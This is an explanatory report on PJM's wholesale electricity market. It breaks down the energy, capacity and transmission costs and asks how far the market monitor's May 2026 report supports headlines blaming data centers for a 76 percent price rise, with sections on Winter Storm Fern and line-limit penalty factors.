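# How PJM's market monitor linked the early 2026 power price surge to data centers

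## What makes up the wholesale price of power in PJM?

PJM Interconnection (PJM) runs the largest wholesale electricity market in the United States and the high-voltage grid across 13 states and Washington, D.C., an area with more than 67 million people (PJM, 2026). PJM owns no power plants and sells nothing to households. It decides which plants run, keeps supply equal to demand, and operates the markets where utilities and other suppliers buy power for their customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates those markets. The states regulate retail rates and the siting of power plants, as Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, written for New Jersey's utility regulator.

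FERC also requires an outside monitor. PJM's is Monitoring Analytics, a company formed in 2008 that PJM documents often call the IMM or MMU. According to its *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), a set of slides for PJM's members, the monitor is independent of the companies that trade in the market, PJM's management and PJM's board. It answers to FERC and the PJM markets, and to the board only for the administration of its contract. It looks for sellers who use market power to raise prices, checks whether the market rules work, and recommends changes. It cannot punish anyone, because FERC handles enforcement.

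PJM's tariff requires the monitor to publish a long annual report on the state of competition and shorter quarterly reports that update parts of it. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) quotes the clause, which lists FERC, the state commissions, and PJM's board, management and members as recipients. The quarterly report of May 2026 reached a much wider audience, because it showed that wholesale power cost about 76 percent more in the first three months of the year than in the same months of 2025, and headlines attributed the rise to data centers.

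PJM's independent market monitor is the main source of figures on what data centers cost, but it also takes a position in the debate about them. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that in November 2026 the monitor joined state ratepayer advocates in urging PJM to delay its next capacity auction until PJM had taken data centers out of the forecast.

The figure in the headlines was the monitor's "total cost of wholesale power". The monitor adds up everything that buyers pay for wholesale electricity in a period and divides by the electricity used. For 2025 that meant $67.0 billion over about 811 million megawatt-hours (MWh), or $82.67 per MWh. The sum has five parts, for which Monitoring Analytics gives these values:

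| Component | What buyers pay for | 2024, $/MWh | 2025, $/MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | The electricity itself | 32.59 | 49.28 |
| Transmission | The high-voltage lines and their expansion | 17.73 | 18.53 |
| Capacity | A commitment to be available in a given year | 3.61 | 13.09 |
| Ancillary services | Short-term reserves, frequency and voltage control, restarting after a blackout | 0.92 | 1.10 |
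| Administration | Mostly PJM's own fees | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Total | | 55.52 | 82.67 |

Transmission charges come from regulated rates and move slowly. Energy and capacity prices come out of markets, and they can multiply within a year.

### The energy price

PJM takes offers from power plants and runs the cheapest first, adding more expensive ones until supply meets demand. The cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour sets the price for everyone, including plants that offered to run for much less.

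Suppose a small system has 500 megawatts (MW) of nuclear power on offer at $10 per MWh, 400 MW of gas at $40 and 200 MW of oil at $150. When demand is 890 MW, the gas plant is the last one needed, so the price is $40 and an hour's electricity costs $35,600. At 1,000 MW the oil plant has to run, so the price for all 1,000 MW rises to $150 and the hour costs $150,000. An increase in demand of about an eighth has more than quadrupled the cost. A rise in the price of gas has a similar effect, because whenever a gas plant is the last one needed, its higher fuel cost raises the price of nuclear, coal and wind power too.

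Gas contributes more to the wholesale price of power in PJM than any other fuel. Monitoring Analytics attributed $22.21 of the average 2025 real-time price of $50.73 to the cost of gas, $3.89 to coal and $2.46 to oil.

The price also depends on where the buyer is, which is why its formal name is locational marginal price (LMP). Power lines lose some energy as heat, and each has limited capacity. When the lines into a city are full, a cheap plant outside cannot send in any more power, so PJM turns up a more expensive plant within the city. The price there rises to what that plant's power costs, while the price outside stays low. The industry calls the difference congestion. Congestion costs in PJM came to about $3.2 billion in 2025, up from about $1.8 billion in 2024.

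Buyers and sellers trade most power a day ahead, hour by hour, and a real-time market settles the differences between plan and outcome. The energy component in the table differs slightly from the average price. It includes "uplift" ($0.94 per MWh in 2025), which PJM pays to plants whose market revenue does not cover the cost of running as instructed, and it subtracts credits ($2.90 per MWh) that return part of the congestion money to buyers.

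### The capacity price

Some plants are needed for only a few very hot or very cold days a year, and energy sales on those days may not cover the cost of keeping them open. PJM therefore pays for availability separately. It holds an auction for each delivery year, which runs from June 1 to May 31, and sellers whose offers are accepted commit to being available that year. The main auction is the Base Residual Auction (the "base auction"). Smaller auctions follow to adjust for changes in forecasts and supply.

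The calculation starts with a forecast of peak load, the highest demand PJM expects in the delivery year. PJM models it from past load, weather patterns, economic growth and appliance use. Utilities report large new customers separately, and PJM reviews those reports and adjusts the forecast. Lahvis and colleagues say most forecast data center load enters the calculation through these adjustments. For 2028/2029, the latest delivery year with an auction result, PJM forecast a peak of 165,954 MW.

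PJM also needs a reserve above the peak, because plants break down and forecasts can be wrong. It wants enough supply that it has to cut customers off on no more than one day in ten years. To work out how large the reserve must be, it simulates 40,300 years using 31 years of weather records. For 2028/2029, the reserve was 20 percent of the peak.

PJM does not count plants at their full size, however. It counts "unforced capacity", which PJM (2025) defines as a plant's maximum output adjusted for how reliably it is likely to perform when the system is most at risk. For 2027/2028, for example, 100 MW of eight-hour battery storage counted as 70 MW. The requirement has to be in the same units, and PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) gives the formula:

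Reliability requirement = forecast peak × (1 + reserve margin) × average accreditation of all plants

With a 20 percent margin and an average accreditation of about 78 percent, the last two terms multiply to 0.9401, and the requirement for 2028/2029 was 156,013 MW. This is less than the forecast peak because it is measured in unforced capacity. The plants that make it up have a full size of about 120 percent of the peak.

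Most electricity customers never face the wholesale price during a shortage, so they cannot show how much reliability they would pay for. PJM therefore draws the auction's demand curve on their behalf. On the current curve, the price is at its maximum when supply is 99 percent of the requirement or less, half the maximum at 101.5 percent, and zero at 106 percent. PJM derives the maximum from the cost of building a new gas-fired turbine, minus part of what the turbine would earn from selling energy.

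The curve is steep. Between its first two points, a 2.5 percent increase in supply (about 3,900 MW in 2028/2029) halves the price, and an equal increase in forecast demand has roughly the opposite effect.

Sellers then offer the lowest price at which they would take on the commitment. Nearly all existing power plants must take part. Customers willing to cut their use when PJM asks, known as demand response, can also choose to submit offers. PJM tests whether a few large sellers could dictate the price, and where the market fails the test, PJM caps the offers of existing plants. The market as a whole failed the test in the last two base auctions.

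PJM ranks the offers from lowest to highest price and finds where they meet the demand curve. That point sets the clearing price, which every accepted seller receives, even one that offered at zero. If the lines into a zone cannot carry enough capacity, the zone clears separately at a higher price. This happened in the auction for 2025/2026. Most of PJM cleared at $269.92 per MW-day, but the Baltimore Gas and Electric zone cleared at $466.35 and the Dominion zone, which includes northern Virginia, cleared at $444.26, according to PJM's *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025).

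For 2028/2029, sellers offered too little capacity to meet PJM's requirement. They offered 139,595 MW, and PJM accepted 138,318 MW at the maximum price, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Utilities that secure capacity for their own areas outside the auction added 10,864 MW, but PJM was still 6,831 MW short.

Suppliers pay the clearing price for their share of the capacity requirement and recover it from their customers. Multiplying the price by the capacity cleared gives $16.4 billion for 2028/2029, but not all of that is a new cost to customers, because some suppliers own plants or hold long-term contracts that offset the charge.

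PJM normally holds the base auction three years before the delivery year, which gives investors time to build. Recent auctions have been held much closer to the delivery year. PJM's *Tighter Supply/Demand Balance Drives Higher Pricing Across the Region* explains that the 2025/2026 auction was planned for May 2022 but suspended while FERC considered new rules. The 2028/2029 auction took place about 23 months ahead. PJM plans to return to the three-year schedule in May 2027.

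A capacity price applies for a whole delivery year, regardless of the weather, and changes on June 1. The first quarter of 2025 fell in the 2024/2025 delivery year, and the first quarter of 2026 fell in 2025/2026, when the capacity price was more than nine times as high. Any comparison of the two quarters includes that increase. Its effect is already visible within 2025. Monitoring Analytics found that capacity averaged 5.4 percent of the monthly cost of wholesale power from January through May and 22.4 percent from June through December.

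### Recent capacity prices in dollars per megawatt-hour

Capacity prices come in dollars per megawatt per day, and energy prices in dollars per megawatt-hour. To compare them, take a customer whose demand peaks at 1 MW and averages 60 percent of that. At $269.92 per MW-day the customer pays $269.92 a day and uses 24 × 0.6 = 14.4 MWh, so capacity costs

269.92 / (24 × 0.6) = $18.74 per MWh

The 60 percent is realistic for PJM as a whole, where load in 2025 averaged 92,568 MW, or 59 percent of the 156,256 MW peak. A customer with a steadier load would pay less per megawatt-hour, because it spreads the same charge over more electricity. The calculation leaves out reserves, but the correction is small because PJM charges for unforced capacity and requires about 0.94 MW of it for each megawatt of peak load.

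A rough check against the monitor's figures supports the conversion. Five months of 2025 at the old price and seven at the new one would average about $11.80 per MWh. The monitor recorded $13.09, which includes the higher-priced Baltimore and Dominion zones.

The table shows the clearing prices for most of PJM in the last five base auctions and the reserve margin PJM obtained in each. The prices and margins come from PJM. The conversion assumes the same 60 percent throughout.

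| Delivery year | Clearing price, $/MW-day | Equivalent, $/MWh | Reserve margin obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | 28.92 | 2.01 | 20.4% |
| 2025/2026 | 269.92 | 18.74 | 18.5% |
| 2026/2027 | 329.17 | 22.86 | 18.9% |
| 2027/2028 | 333.44 | 23.16 | 14.9% |
| 2028/2029 | 325.00 | 22.57 | 14.7% |

The last three prices, starting with 2026/2027, come from the only auctions held so far under a temporary price cap, and all three equal the cap. Without it, supply and demand would have set higher prices. The cap followed a complaint that Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, filed with FERC in December 2024, arguing that PJM's maximum price was too high. PJM agreed to a temporary cap and floor, which it has since extended to four auctions. For 2027/2028, Monitoring Analytics calculated that sellers would have received $26.3 billion without these limits, 60 percent more than the actual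 $16.4 billion.

For the same reason, the small fall to $325.00 does not show that pressure on prices has eased. The cap was $256.75 per MW-day of full plant size in both 2027/2028 and 2028/2029, and only the factor that converts it to unforced capacity changed.

PJM has scheduled its next base auction, which covers 2029/2030, for December 9, 2026, with a cap of $337.83. Focal News reported on December 2 in *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026) that consumer advocates from five states have asked FERC to postpone the auction and that PJM's board has declined to do so itself.

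Households pay a different price from any of these figures, because their bills also cover the local distribution network and other retail charges, and because many suppliers buy ahead under contracts that delay or soften the effect of wholesale price changes. In New Jersey, average bills rose by roughly 17 to 20 percent in 2025, according to Lahvis and colleagues, while the total cost of wholesale power across PJM rose by 49 percent.

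## What did the May 2026 report find, and which costs drove the rise?

On May 14, 2026, the monitor published its report on the first three months of the year. The total cost of wholesale power averaged $136.53 per MWh, up $58.75, or 75.5 percent, from $77.78 in the same months of 2025. The monitor announced the report in a press release, Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026).

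PJM's members had seen the cost figures three weeks earlier, on April 22, in Monitoring Analytics' slides, *Market Monitor Report* (2026), which give the full breakdown. PJM has no competing calculation because, according to PJM (2026), the monitor is now solely responsible for calculating and publishing the wholesale cost.

The table sets the two quarters side by side. The last column divides each component's rise by the total rise of $58.75.

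| Component | Jan–Mar 2025, $/MWh | Jan–Mar 2026, $/MWh | Rise, $/MWh | Growth of the component | Share of the total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 54.67 | 97.56 | 42.90 | 78.5% | 73.0% |
| Capacity | 3.57 | 17.78 | 14.21 | 398.1% | 24.2% |
| Transmission | 17.86 | 18.80 | 0.94 | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| Ancillary services | 1.02 | 1.73 | 0.71 | 69.0% | 1.2% |
| Administration | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
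| Total | 77.78 | 136.53 | 58.75 | 75.5% | 100.0% |

Energy made up nearly three quarters of the rise, and capacity about a quarter. Everything else together came to less than 3 percent.

The press release gives increases of 78.5 percent for energy, 398.1 percent for capacity and 5.3 percent for transmission, each measured against that component's own level a year earlier. These growth rates are easy to misread as shares of the total increase because the sentence begins "Of the $58.75 increase", but they add up to 482 percent. One paragraph earlier, the release uses almost the same wording for the causes of higher energy prices, and there the percentages are shares.

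The 398 percent increase in capacity costs is so large partly because capacity was unusually cheap in early 2025. David Gardiner and Associates' *PJM Wholesale Cost Updates Based on IMM Data* (2026), a set of charts prepared for the region's consumer advocates, shows the monitor's figures back to 2001. Capacity cost $3.65 per MWh in 2024, the lowest annual figure since 2006. From 2009 to 2021 it never cost less than $7.51, and it peaked at $14.18 in 2010. The early 2026 cost of $17.78 is higher than in any earlier year of the series and about 25 percent above the 2010 peak, before adjusting for inflation. But the 398 percent increase greatly exaggerates how far the cost had moved from its usual level.

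Buyers paid a total of $29.1 billion for the quarter, up from $16.1 billion. They used only 3.1 percent more electricity, so nearly all of the extra $13.0 billion came from the higher cost of each megawatt-hour. The breakdown is nearly the same for the rise in total dollars, with energy accounting for 73 percent and capacity for 23 percent.

The energy component also rose by more than the average real-time price, which the monitor highlighted in the release. That price rose by $35.37 per MWh, from $52.20 to $87.57, while day-ahead purchases, which make up most of the energy component, rose by $42.06, from $53.00 to $95.06. Uplift payments to power plants doubled from $2.27 to $4.61.

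The two main credits that return congestion money to buyers also grew, from $2.08 to $4.11 per MWh, which offset part of the increase. Congestion costs quadrupled, from $503 million to $2,015 million. The monitor argues that customers should get all of this money back, which would have made the offset larger. It calculates that they recovered only 55.3 percent of what they paid in congestion between June 2025 and March 2026.

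Higher energy prices raised power plants' earnings. The monitor estimates what a hypothetical new plant would have earned in the energy market after its running costs. These estimated earnings were 213 percent higher than a year earlier for a gas turbine that runs mainly when demand is high, 64 percent higher for a nuclear plant, and 10 percent higher for a solar farm.

### The monthly figures

The quarterly average combines a very expensive January with a March in which energy cost almost the same as a year earlier. The figures in the next table are in dollars per MWh. Those for 2025 and January through March 2026 come from the April slides, so they match the May report, and those for April through July 2026 come from Monitoring Analytics' August slides.

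| Month | Energy 2025 | Energy 2026 | Capacity 2025 | Capacity 2026 | Total 2025 | Total 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 71.90 | 157.01 | 3.33 | 15.90 | 92.97 | 192.63 |
| February | 48.15 | 82.44 | 3.49 | 17.00 | 70.82 | 120.17 |
| March | 39.66 | 40.39 | 3.96 | 20.94 | 65.84 | 84.85 |
| April | 43.09 | 44.02 | 4.14 | 22.46 | 70.57 | 91.42 |
| May | 34.35 | 45.27 | 4.16 | 22.13 | 61.78 | 91.71 |
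| June | 50.51 | 50.49 | 18.12 | 20.22 | 87.68 | 91.84 |
| July | 62.37 | 86.90 | 16.30 | 18.09 | 95.74 | 124.30 |

In January, energy cost more than twice as much as a year earlier. Late that month, Winter Storm Fern and the long cold spell that followed pushed up gas and power prices. Multiplying the monthly costs by the electricity used gives an energy bill of about $12.5 billion for January 2026, up from $5.7 billion a year earlier. That $6.8 billion increase is just over half of the quarter's $13.0 billion rise. Energy costs rose by another $2.5 billion in February and only $0.1 billion in March.

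By March the energy price had returned to about its level of a year before, but the total was still $19.01 higher. Capacity accounted for $16.98 of that rise, or 89 percent. In April it accounted for $18.32 of a $20.85 rise. January's rise, by contrast, came overwhelmingly from energy.

The capacity cost per megawatt-hour also changes from month to month, even though the auction price was the same from June 2025 through May 2026. Buyers pay for capacity by the day, and the monitor divides the charge by the electricity they use. Capacity market charges were about $1.35 billion in both January and March 2026, but customers used 79.5 million MWh in January and only 64.3 million in March, so the cost per megawatt-hour was lower in January. Cold weather thus raised the energy cost per megawatt-hour and slightly lowered the capacity cost.

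Capacity prices rose sharply on June 1, 2025, so from June 2026 onward the year-over-year comparison includes high capacity prices in both years. The total in June 2026 was only $4.16 higher than a year before. Capacity contributed $2.10 of this increase, and energy was two cents cheaper.

For most of PJM, the capacity price rose by 22 percent on June 1, 2026. But customers in the Baltimore and Dominion zones had been paying far more than the rest, and the new price cap lowered their price. The average capacity cost per megawatt-hour therefore rose by only 12 percent from June 2025 to June 2026.

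The total was also much higher in July, rising $28.56 from a year earlier to $124.30 per MWh. This time, most of the increase ($24.53) came from energy. Capacity still cost $18.09 per MWh, far more than in early 2025, but it accounted for only $1.79 of the year-on-year increase.

The same shift will affect comparisons for the rest of 2026. From August through December 2025, capacity already cost between $18 and $23 per MWh, and the monthly total ranged from $75.07 to $93.86. In every month from June through December 2025, capacity cost more than transmission. That had not happened since transmission overtook capacity in 2019, according to Monitoring Analytics.

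The headline increase shrinks as more months enter the average. It was 75.5 percent for January through March, 50.3 percent for January through June, the period Monitoring Analytics covered in its July slides, and 46.5 percent for January through July. Growth in capacity costs fell faster over the same periods, from 398.1 percent to 207.1 percent and then 138.5 percent. Capacity's share of the total increase rose from 24 percent in the first quarter to 34 percent for the half-year, as spring months with milder prices were added, then fell to 30 percent once July was included.

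The monitor revises its monthly figures as credits and other settlements come in. It lowered January 2026 from $192.63 to $191.00, mainly because one congestion credit turned out to be larger. It raised June from $89.19 in the July slides to $91.84 in August, mainly because another congestion credit turned out to be smaller. July's $124.30 is a first figure and may change by a similar amount. The revisions change the first-quarter results only slightly, bringing the average to about $135.88 and the rise to 74.7 percent instead of 75.5.

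### Data centers in the report and in the headlines

Within a day of the report, several news organizations had attributed the whole increase to data centers. Bloomberg's *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026) attributed it to "rampant demand from data centers". Marshall's (2026) headline in E&E News, an energy news service, was *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices*. In *Datacenters slurping juice help drive 75% jump in PJM power prices*, published by the technology site The Register, Vigliarolo (2026) wrote that prices had nearly doubled "thanks to demand from datacenters".

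The monitor blamed data centers for conditions in the capacity market, which accounted for 24 percent of the rise in total cost. The quarterly report, as quoted by Vigliarolo, calls data center growth "the primary reason for recent and expected capacity market conditions". The monitor lists those conditions as growth in forecast load, the tight balance of supply and demand, and high prices. It adds that the capacity market would not have become so tight without data center growth. The headlines applied this explanation of capacity prices to the increase in total cost.

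If capacity costs had risen as they did but every other cost had stayed at its early 2025 level, the total would have gone from $77.78 to $91.99, an increase of 18 percent. The actual increase was 76 percent, so capacity costs explain only a small part of it, even if data centers caused all of the rise in those costs.

In its July slides, Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, attributed only part of the rise in capacity costs to data centers.

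The press release is clearer on this point than the passages that reporters quoted. It mentions data centers once, in a sentence about the capacity auctions. For the increase in energy prices, the monitor lists fuel costs, penalty prices for overloaded transmission lines, market power and a few smaller items, but not data centers. Data centers may still have raised energy prices, since any large increase in demand can, and a list of price components would not show that effect separately. But the release offers no support for attributing the energy increase, and with it most of the 76 percent, to data centers.

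Some of the confusion is understandable, because the monitor also wrote that "the price impacts on customers have been very large and are not reversible", which Marshall quotes. Out of context, readers could take "price impacts" to mean the price of power in general.

Bloomberg reported that data center load in the last two capacity auctions had added $13.8 billion to customers' costs. That amount is separate from the $13.0 billion rise in the quarter's total cost. The auctions were for the delivery years starting in June 2026 and June 2027, so customers had not paid any of the $13.8 billion by the end of March.

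"Power bill" in Bloomberg's headline is also misleading, since the 76 percent refers to wholesale costs. The same article cites an estimate from ComEd, the largest electric utility in Illinois, that a capacity auction held the year before would raise the average household's bill by $2 to $3 a month.

Other coverage stayed closer to what the monitor had published. The Pennsylvania news site MyChesCo, in *PJM Power Costs Surge as Capacity Prices Spike on Data Center Demand* (2026), linked data centers to capacity and attributed the energy increase to fuel, transmission constraints and market power. Its later story on the half-year figures, *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge* (2026), made the same distinction in its headline.

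By late August the monitor had published an estimate of how much data centers contributed to the total cost. Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far*, reported that data centers accounted for $10.48 of the average $116.53 per MWh from January through July. The estimate covers only capacity market costs and, as Utility Dive (2026) noted, leaves out any effect of data centers on energy or transmission costs. The 9 percent is a share of the total cost, so it is not directly comparable to the 76 percent in the May headlines, which was a year-on-year increase.

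### The monitor's verdicts on competition

The monitor also has to judge whether each market is competitive. In the May release, Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, said the energy market produced competitive results in the first three months of 2026, but the capacity auctions for 2025/2026, 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 did not, "primarily as a result of forecast demand for data centers". Only the 2025/2026 auction affected what customers paid in the first quarter.

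The monitor called the energy market competitive, even though energy costs rose by 78.5 percent in the quarter, because its test compares sellers' offers with their costs. In a competitive market, a plant offers electricity at roughly its short-run marginal cost, the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour. If gas becomes three times as expensive, a gas plant can triple its offer and still behave competitively. The monitor found that the plants setting the price made offers at or close to their marginal costs on average. It added that some had charged high markups and that these had affected prices.

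Bowring's main stated reason for calling PJM's capacity market uncompetitive was the demand that PJM expects from data centers. The market also fails the standard test of whether sellers have the power to push prices up, which is the usual reason economists call a market uncompetitive. Bowring's wording about data centers became firmer over the spring. In March, when the annual report was released, he said "in significant part", according to MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not*. In the May release, the word was "primarily".

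PJM disputes the monitor's conclusion more than the facts behind it. PJM spokesperson Jeff Shields told Marshall that the higher prices were "an accurate indication of the tightening supply and demand condition" and that the markets were working correctly. The monitor also describes supply as tight. PJM considers high prices appropriate in those conditions because they encourage investors to build power plants and customers to use less. The monitor believes that data centers, a fast-growing group of customers, have pushed up prices for everyone else, and it doubts that supply can catch up with their demand in the foreseeable future.

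Most of the first-quarter rise came through the energy market, which the monitor considers competitive, while its criticism of data centers was aimed at the capacity market. This complicates the simplest account, in which data centers caused the price surge. On November 12, 2026, Monitoring Analytics announced its report on the first nine months of the year under the same headline as in May, and again found the energy market's results competitive.

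## Why were energy prices so high in January and February 2026?

The average real-time energy price rose by $35.37 per MWh, from $52.20 to $87.57. To explain the increase, the monitor looks at what set the price in each five-minute interval. This is usually the power plant that would have supplied the next megawatt-hour, and the monitor breaks that plant's offer into its parts.

If a gas plant sets the price at $60 with an offer made up of $40 for gas, $5 for emission permits, $5 for maintenance and $10 of markup, the monitor counts $40 of the price as fuel. It does this even for electricity that a nuclear plant generated in the same five minutes, because every seller received $60. When power lines are full, different plants set the price in different places, and the monitor weights each plant by its effect on the average price. When no plant can relieve an overloaded line, an administrative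 penalty becomes part of the price.

If demand grows and PJM turns to an oil plant, the monitor records a rise in oil costs, whatever caused the extra demand.

The table shows first-quarter results from the May press release and half-year results from Monitoring Analytics' August slides. "Other" for the first quarter is the $35.37 minus the components in the release.

| Component of the energy price | Rise, Jan–Mar, $/MWh | Share of the Jan–Mar rise | Rise, Jan–Jun, $/MWh |
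|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel and consumables | 14.92 | 42.2% | 7.26 |
| Transmission constraint penalty factors | 9.73 | 27.5% | 9.43 |
| Market power | 3.56 | 10.1% | 1.82 |
| Emissions | 1.26 | 3.6% | 1.06 |
| Scarcity | 0.85 | 2.4% | −1.24 |
| Demand response | 0.18 | 0.5% | −1.16 |
| Price cap | −0.03 | −0.1% | 0.16 |
| Other | 4.90 | 13.9% | 3.46 |
| Total | 35.37 | 100% | 20.79 |

Fuel and penalty factors together explain about 70 percent of the first-quarter rise. The half-year average implies that fuel contributed slightly less from April through June than a year earlier, while penalty factors added roughly $9 per MWh, almost as much as in the winter. Cold weather therefore explains the fuel increase much better than it explains the penalty factors.

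In the half-year figures, "market power" combines markups with two items that plants may include in their cost-based offers, a 10 percent adder and variable maintenance. The adder rises automatically with fuel costs. About half of the half-year increase came from markups. High markups added $6.02 to the price, up from $3.17, while plants that offered below their estimated cost lowered it by $5.55, up from $3.59.

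The emissions component also includes costs other than permits. Its largest increase over the half-year came from an allowance that lets plants with limited running hours charge for the later profit they give up by running now.

Scarcity pricing, which applies when PJM runs short of reserves, was rare in the first quarter. PJM's *Markets Report* (2026) of February 19 lists 22 five-minute intervals of it in January, and PJM's *Markets Report* (2026) of March 25 lists 38 in February. Another 21 in March brought the quarter's total to less than seven hours. Several of the February shortages came after the long cold spell had ended. On February 9, for example, demand exceeded the forecast just before the morning peak, according to PJM (2026).

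The demand response component reflects PJM's payments to customers for cutting their electricity use during the storm, at prices the customers had set in advance. The cap, which limits the system-wide part of the energy price to $3,700 per MWh, had little effect.

The May release does not break down the remaining $4.90. Over the half-year, the largest item in the same group was coordination with neighboring grids, in which one operator adjusts its plants to relieve the other's lines. Its contribution to the price rose from $0.71 to $2.94 per MWh.

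### Winter Storm Fern

Winter Storm Fern crossed the region from January 23 to 26, and severe cold continued after it passed. *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), a presentation for the monitor, examined the ten days from January 24 through February 2. Hourly demand averaged 125,573 MW, 5.6 percent more than in any other ten-day period in PJM's history. Energy prices averaged $362 per MWh in the day-ahead market and $290 in real time.

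Those ten days account for almost the whole increase in the quarterly average. They made up 14 percent of the electricity used in the quarter but about 47 percent of its value at average real-time prices. On the other 80 days the price averaged roughly $54, close to the $52.20 of early 2025. The 2025 average also includes a cold spell, so the comparison makes the rest of the winter look a little more normal than it was, but most of the increase clearly came from those ten days.

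Expensive natural gas was the main reason. Gas is priced per million British thermal units (MMBtu), and a typical gas plant needs about 8 MMBtu to produce a megawatt-hour. The fuel for that megawatt-hour costs about $32 when gas is $4 per MMBtu and about $800 when gas is $100. Prices at trading hubs in the Northeast exceeded $100 on January 27, and gas was more expensive than oil for most of the ten days.

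The national gas price rose far less. The consultancy CBRE reported that the March futures price at Henry Hub, the Louisiana benchmark, went from $2.60 to $4.40, while some regional prices reached $282. It blamed frozen production and full pipelines. Pipeline restrictions also made plants in PJM less flexible. On most days of the storm, owners of about 13,900 MW of capacity told PJM that the restrictions forced their plants to run longer than usual once started.

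After the storm, the monitor asked owners of gas plants for records of their purchases from January 24 through 31. The 86 companies that replied had bought 84.8 million MMBtu and resold 4.2 million. The difference would run about 52,000 MW of typical gas plants around the clock for eight days. Monitoring Analytics published these daily figures:

| Gas day | Purchases, million MMBtu | Bought before the storm | Bought for the next day | Bought the same day |
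|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 24 | 10.2 | 25.2% | 70.2% | 3.9% |
| January 25 | 10.2 | 25.4% | 69.3% | 4.7% |
| January 26 | 11.0 | 23.2% | 70.4% | 5.8% |
| January 27 | 11.1 | 23.1% | 69.3% | 5.0% |
| January 28 | 10.5 | 23.8% | 69.8% | 5.7% |
| January 29 | 11.2 | 22.5% | 71.2% | 5.6% |
| January 30 | 10.3 | 24.8% | 65.5% | 8.3% |
| January 31 | 10.3 | 24.9% | 63.7% | 9.9% |

Companies bought the remaining 1 percent or so further ahead. Only about a quarter of the gas was bought before the storm, so plant owners bought most of the rest when prices were highest.

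For Saturday, January 24, through Monday, January 26, buyers got about three quarters of their next-day gas in packages covering several days. Plant owners therefore had to commit to Monday's gas before PJM's day-ahead market had determined whether their plants would run that day.

Because gas was so expensive, PJM used more oil and coal. Oil plants produced an average of 3,516 MW, almost six times their 2025 average, and coal plants produced 74 percent more than their average. Gas plants still supplied 43 percent of the power. Oil stocks were limited, so PJM held back some oil-fired plants to save fuel for the expected peaks. Owners limited the running time of 2,139 MW of capacity on January 24 because of low fuel stocks, and that figure rose to 3,586 MW on February 2.

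Many plants also failed. On Sunday, January 25, outages reached 21,000 MW, or about 16 percent of afternoon demand, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *‘Real Questions About Winter Performance’ as Cold Triggers Power Plant Outages* (2026). Forced outages in PJM averaged 11,454 MW over the 13 months through February.

Lack of fuel caused few of these failures. Romero Luna put fuel-related outages at about 1,600 MW at the peak of Fern, down from about 9,500 MW in Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. Outages from equipment problems reached 18,000 MW, compared with 28,000 MW in Elliott. Most gas plants could get gas during Fern, but at a very high price. Outages fell since Elliott partly because PJM started plants before the cold could stop them from starting. In a 2025 survey, owners of about 9,000 MW of capacity had said their plants could not start reliably between 10°F and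 20°F.

### Penalty factors and the dispute over line limits

When no available plant can keep the flow on a power line below its limit, PJM's software lets the flow exceed the limit and includes a transmission constraint penalty factor in the price. This penalty works like a shortage price for space on the line. The default in the real-time market is $2,000 per MWh.

Suppose a city uses 1,140 MW. One line can bring in up to 1,000 MW of power at $40 per MWh, and a plant in the city can produce up to 150 MW at $300. The line carries 1,000 MW, the local plant produces the other 140 MW, and the price in the city is $300.

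Suppose the grid operator lowers the line's limit in the software by 5 percent, to 950 MW. The city then needs 190 MW from a plant that can produce only 150. The plant runs at full output, the line carries 990 MW, and the software registers a violation, even though the flow is below the line's real limit of 1,000 MW. The price in the city becomes $40 plus the $2,000 penalty. The cost of an hour's electricity rises from $342,000 to about $2.3 million.

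In a real network, power flows along many lines at once, and a penalty on one line raises prices more in some places than in others. Violations on high-voltage lines have the widest effect. On PJM's 500-kilovolt lines, which carry power over long distances, violations rose from 1,865 in the first half of 2025 to 8,920 in the first half of 2026. The monitor says this increase occurred mainly during Fern. Across all voltages, violations rose from 11,972 to 22,551. These figures count one violation for each overloaded line in each five-minute interval.

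In 8,509 of the 8,920 violations at 500 kV, or 95 percent, PJM had lowered the limit in its software, typically by 5 percent. The monitor believes PJM should not do this without much more analysis, including of how much each line can carry under current conditions. Lines can carry more in cold air, for example, and can tolerate a small overload for a short time. The monitor considers about 94 percent of the penalties from lowered limits incorrect.

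Penalty factors added $5.97 billion to the real-time cost of energy in the first half of 2026, $3.87 billion more than a year earlier. The total real-time cost was $29.4 billion, up $8.9 billion. The August slides present the $3.9 billion and $8.9 billion as totals, but the accompanying table shows that they are increases. All these amounts only approximate what customers paid, because they apply real-time prices to all the electricity used, while most power trades a day ahead.

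PJM had defended the practice in August 2025, when the argument was about 2024 prices. Monitoring Analytics' *2024 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2025) had attributed 52.4 percent of that year's much smaller price increase to penalty factors. PJM (2025) wrote that operators lower the limits in the software to get power plants to respond in time, and that the official ratings of the lines do not change. Plants sometimes follow instructions slowly, solar and wind output can change quickly, and power flows from neighboring grids can differ from the schedule. A lower limit gives operators a margin before the line is overloaded. PJM called this a tool its operators "must use today" to keep the system reliable.

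PJM also rejected the monitor's way of measuring the effect on prices. It said the monitor had not rerun the market software with different limits, and that even a rerun would miss how plants would have responded to different instructions.

That objection has some merit. The monitor's breakdown shows how much of the price came from penalties, and that amount is more than customers would have saved if PJM had left the limits alone. In the example, restoring the full limit removes a $2,000 penalty, but the price falls only to $300 because the city still needs its expensive local plant. But PJM does not dispute in its response that lowered limits trigger penalty prices, and it offers no estimate of its own.

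The practice alone cannot explain the jump from 2025 to 2026, because the monitor has objected to it since 2015. Lines must also have come close to their limits much more often.

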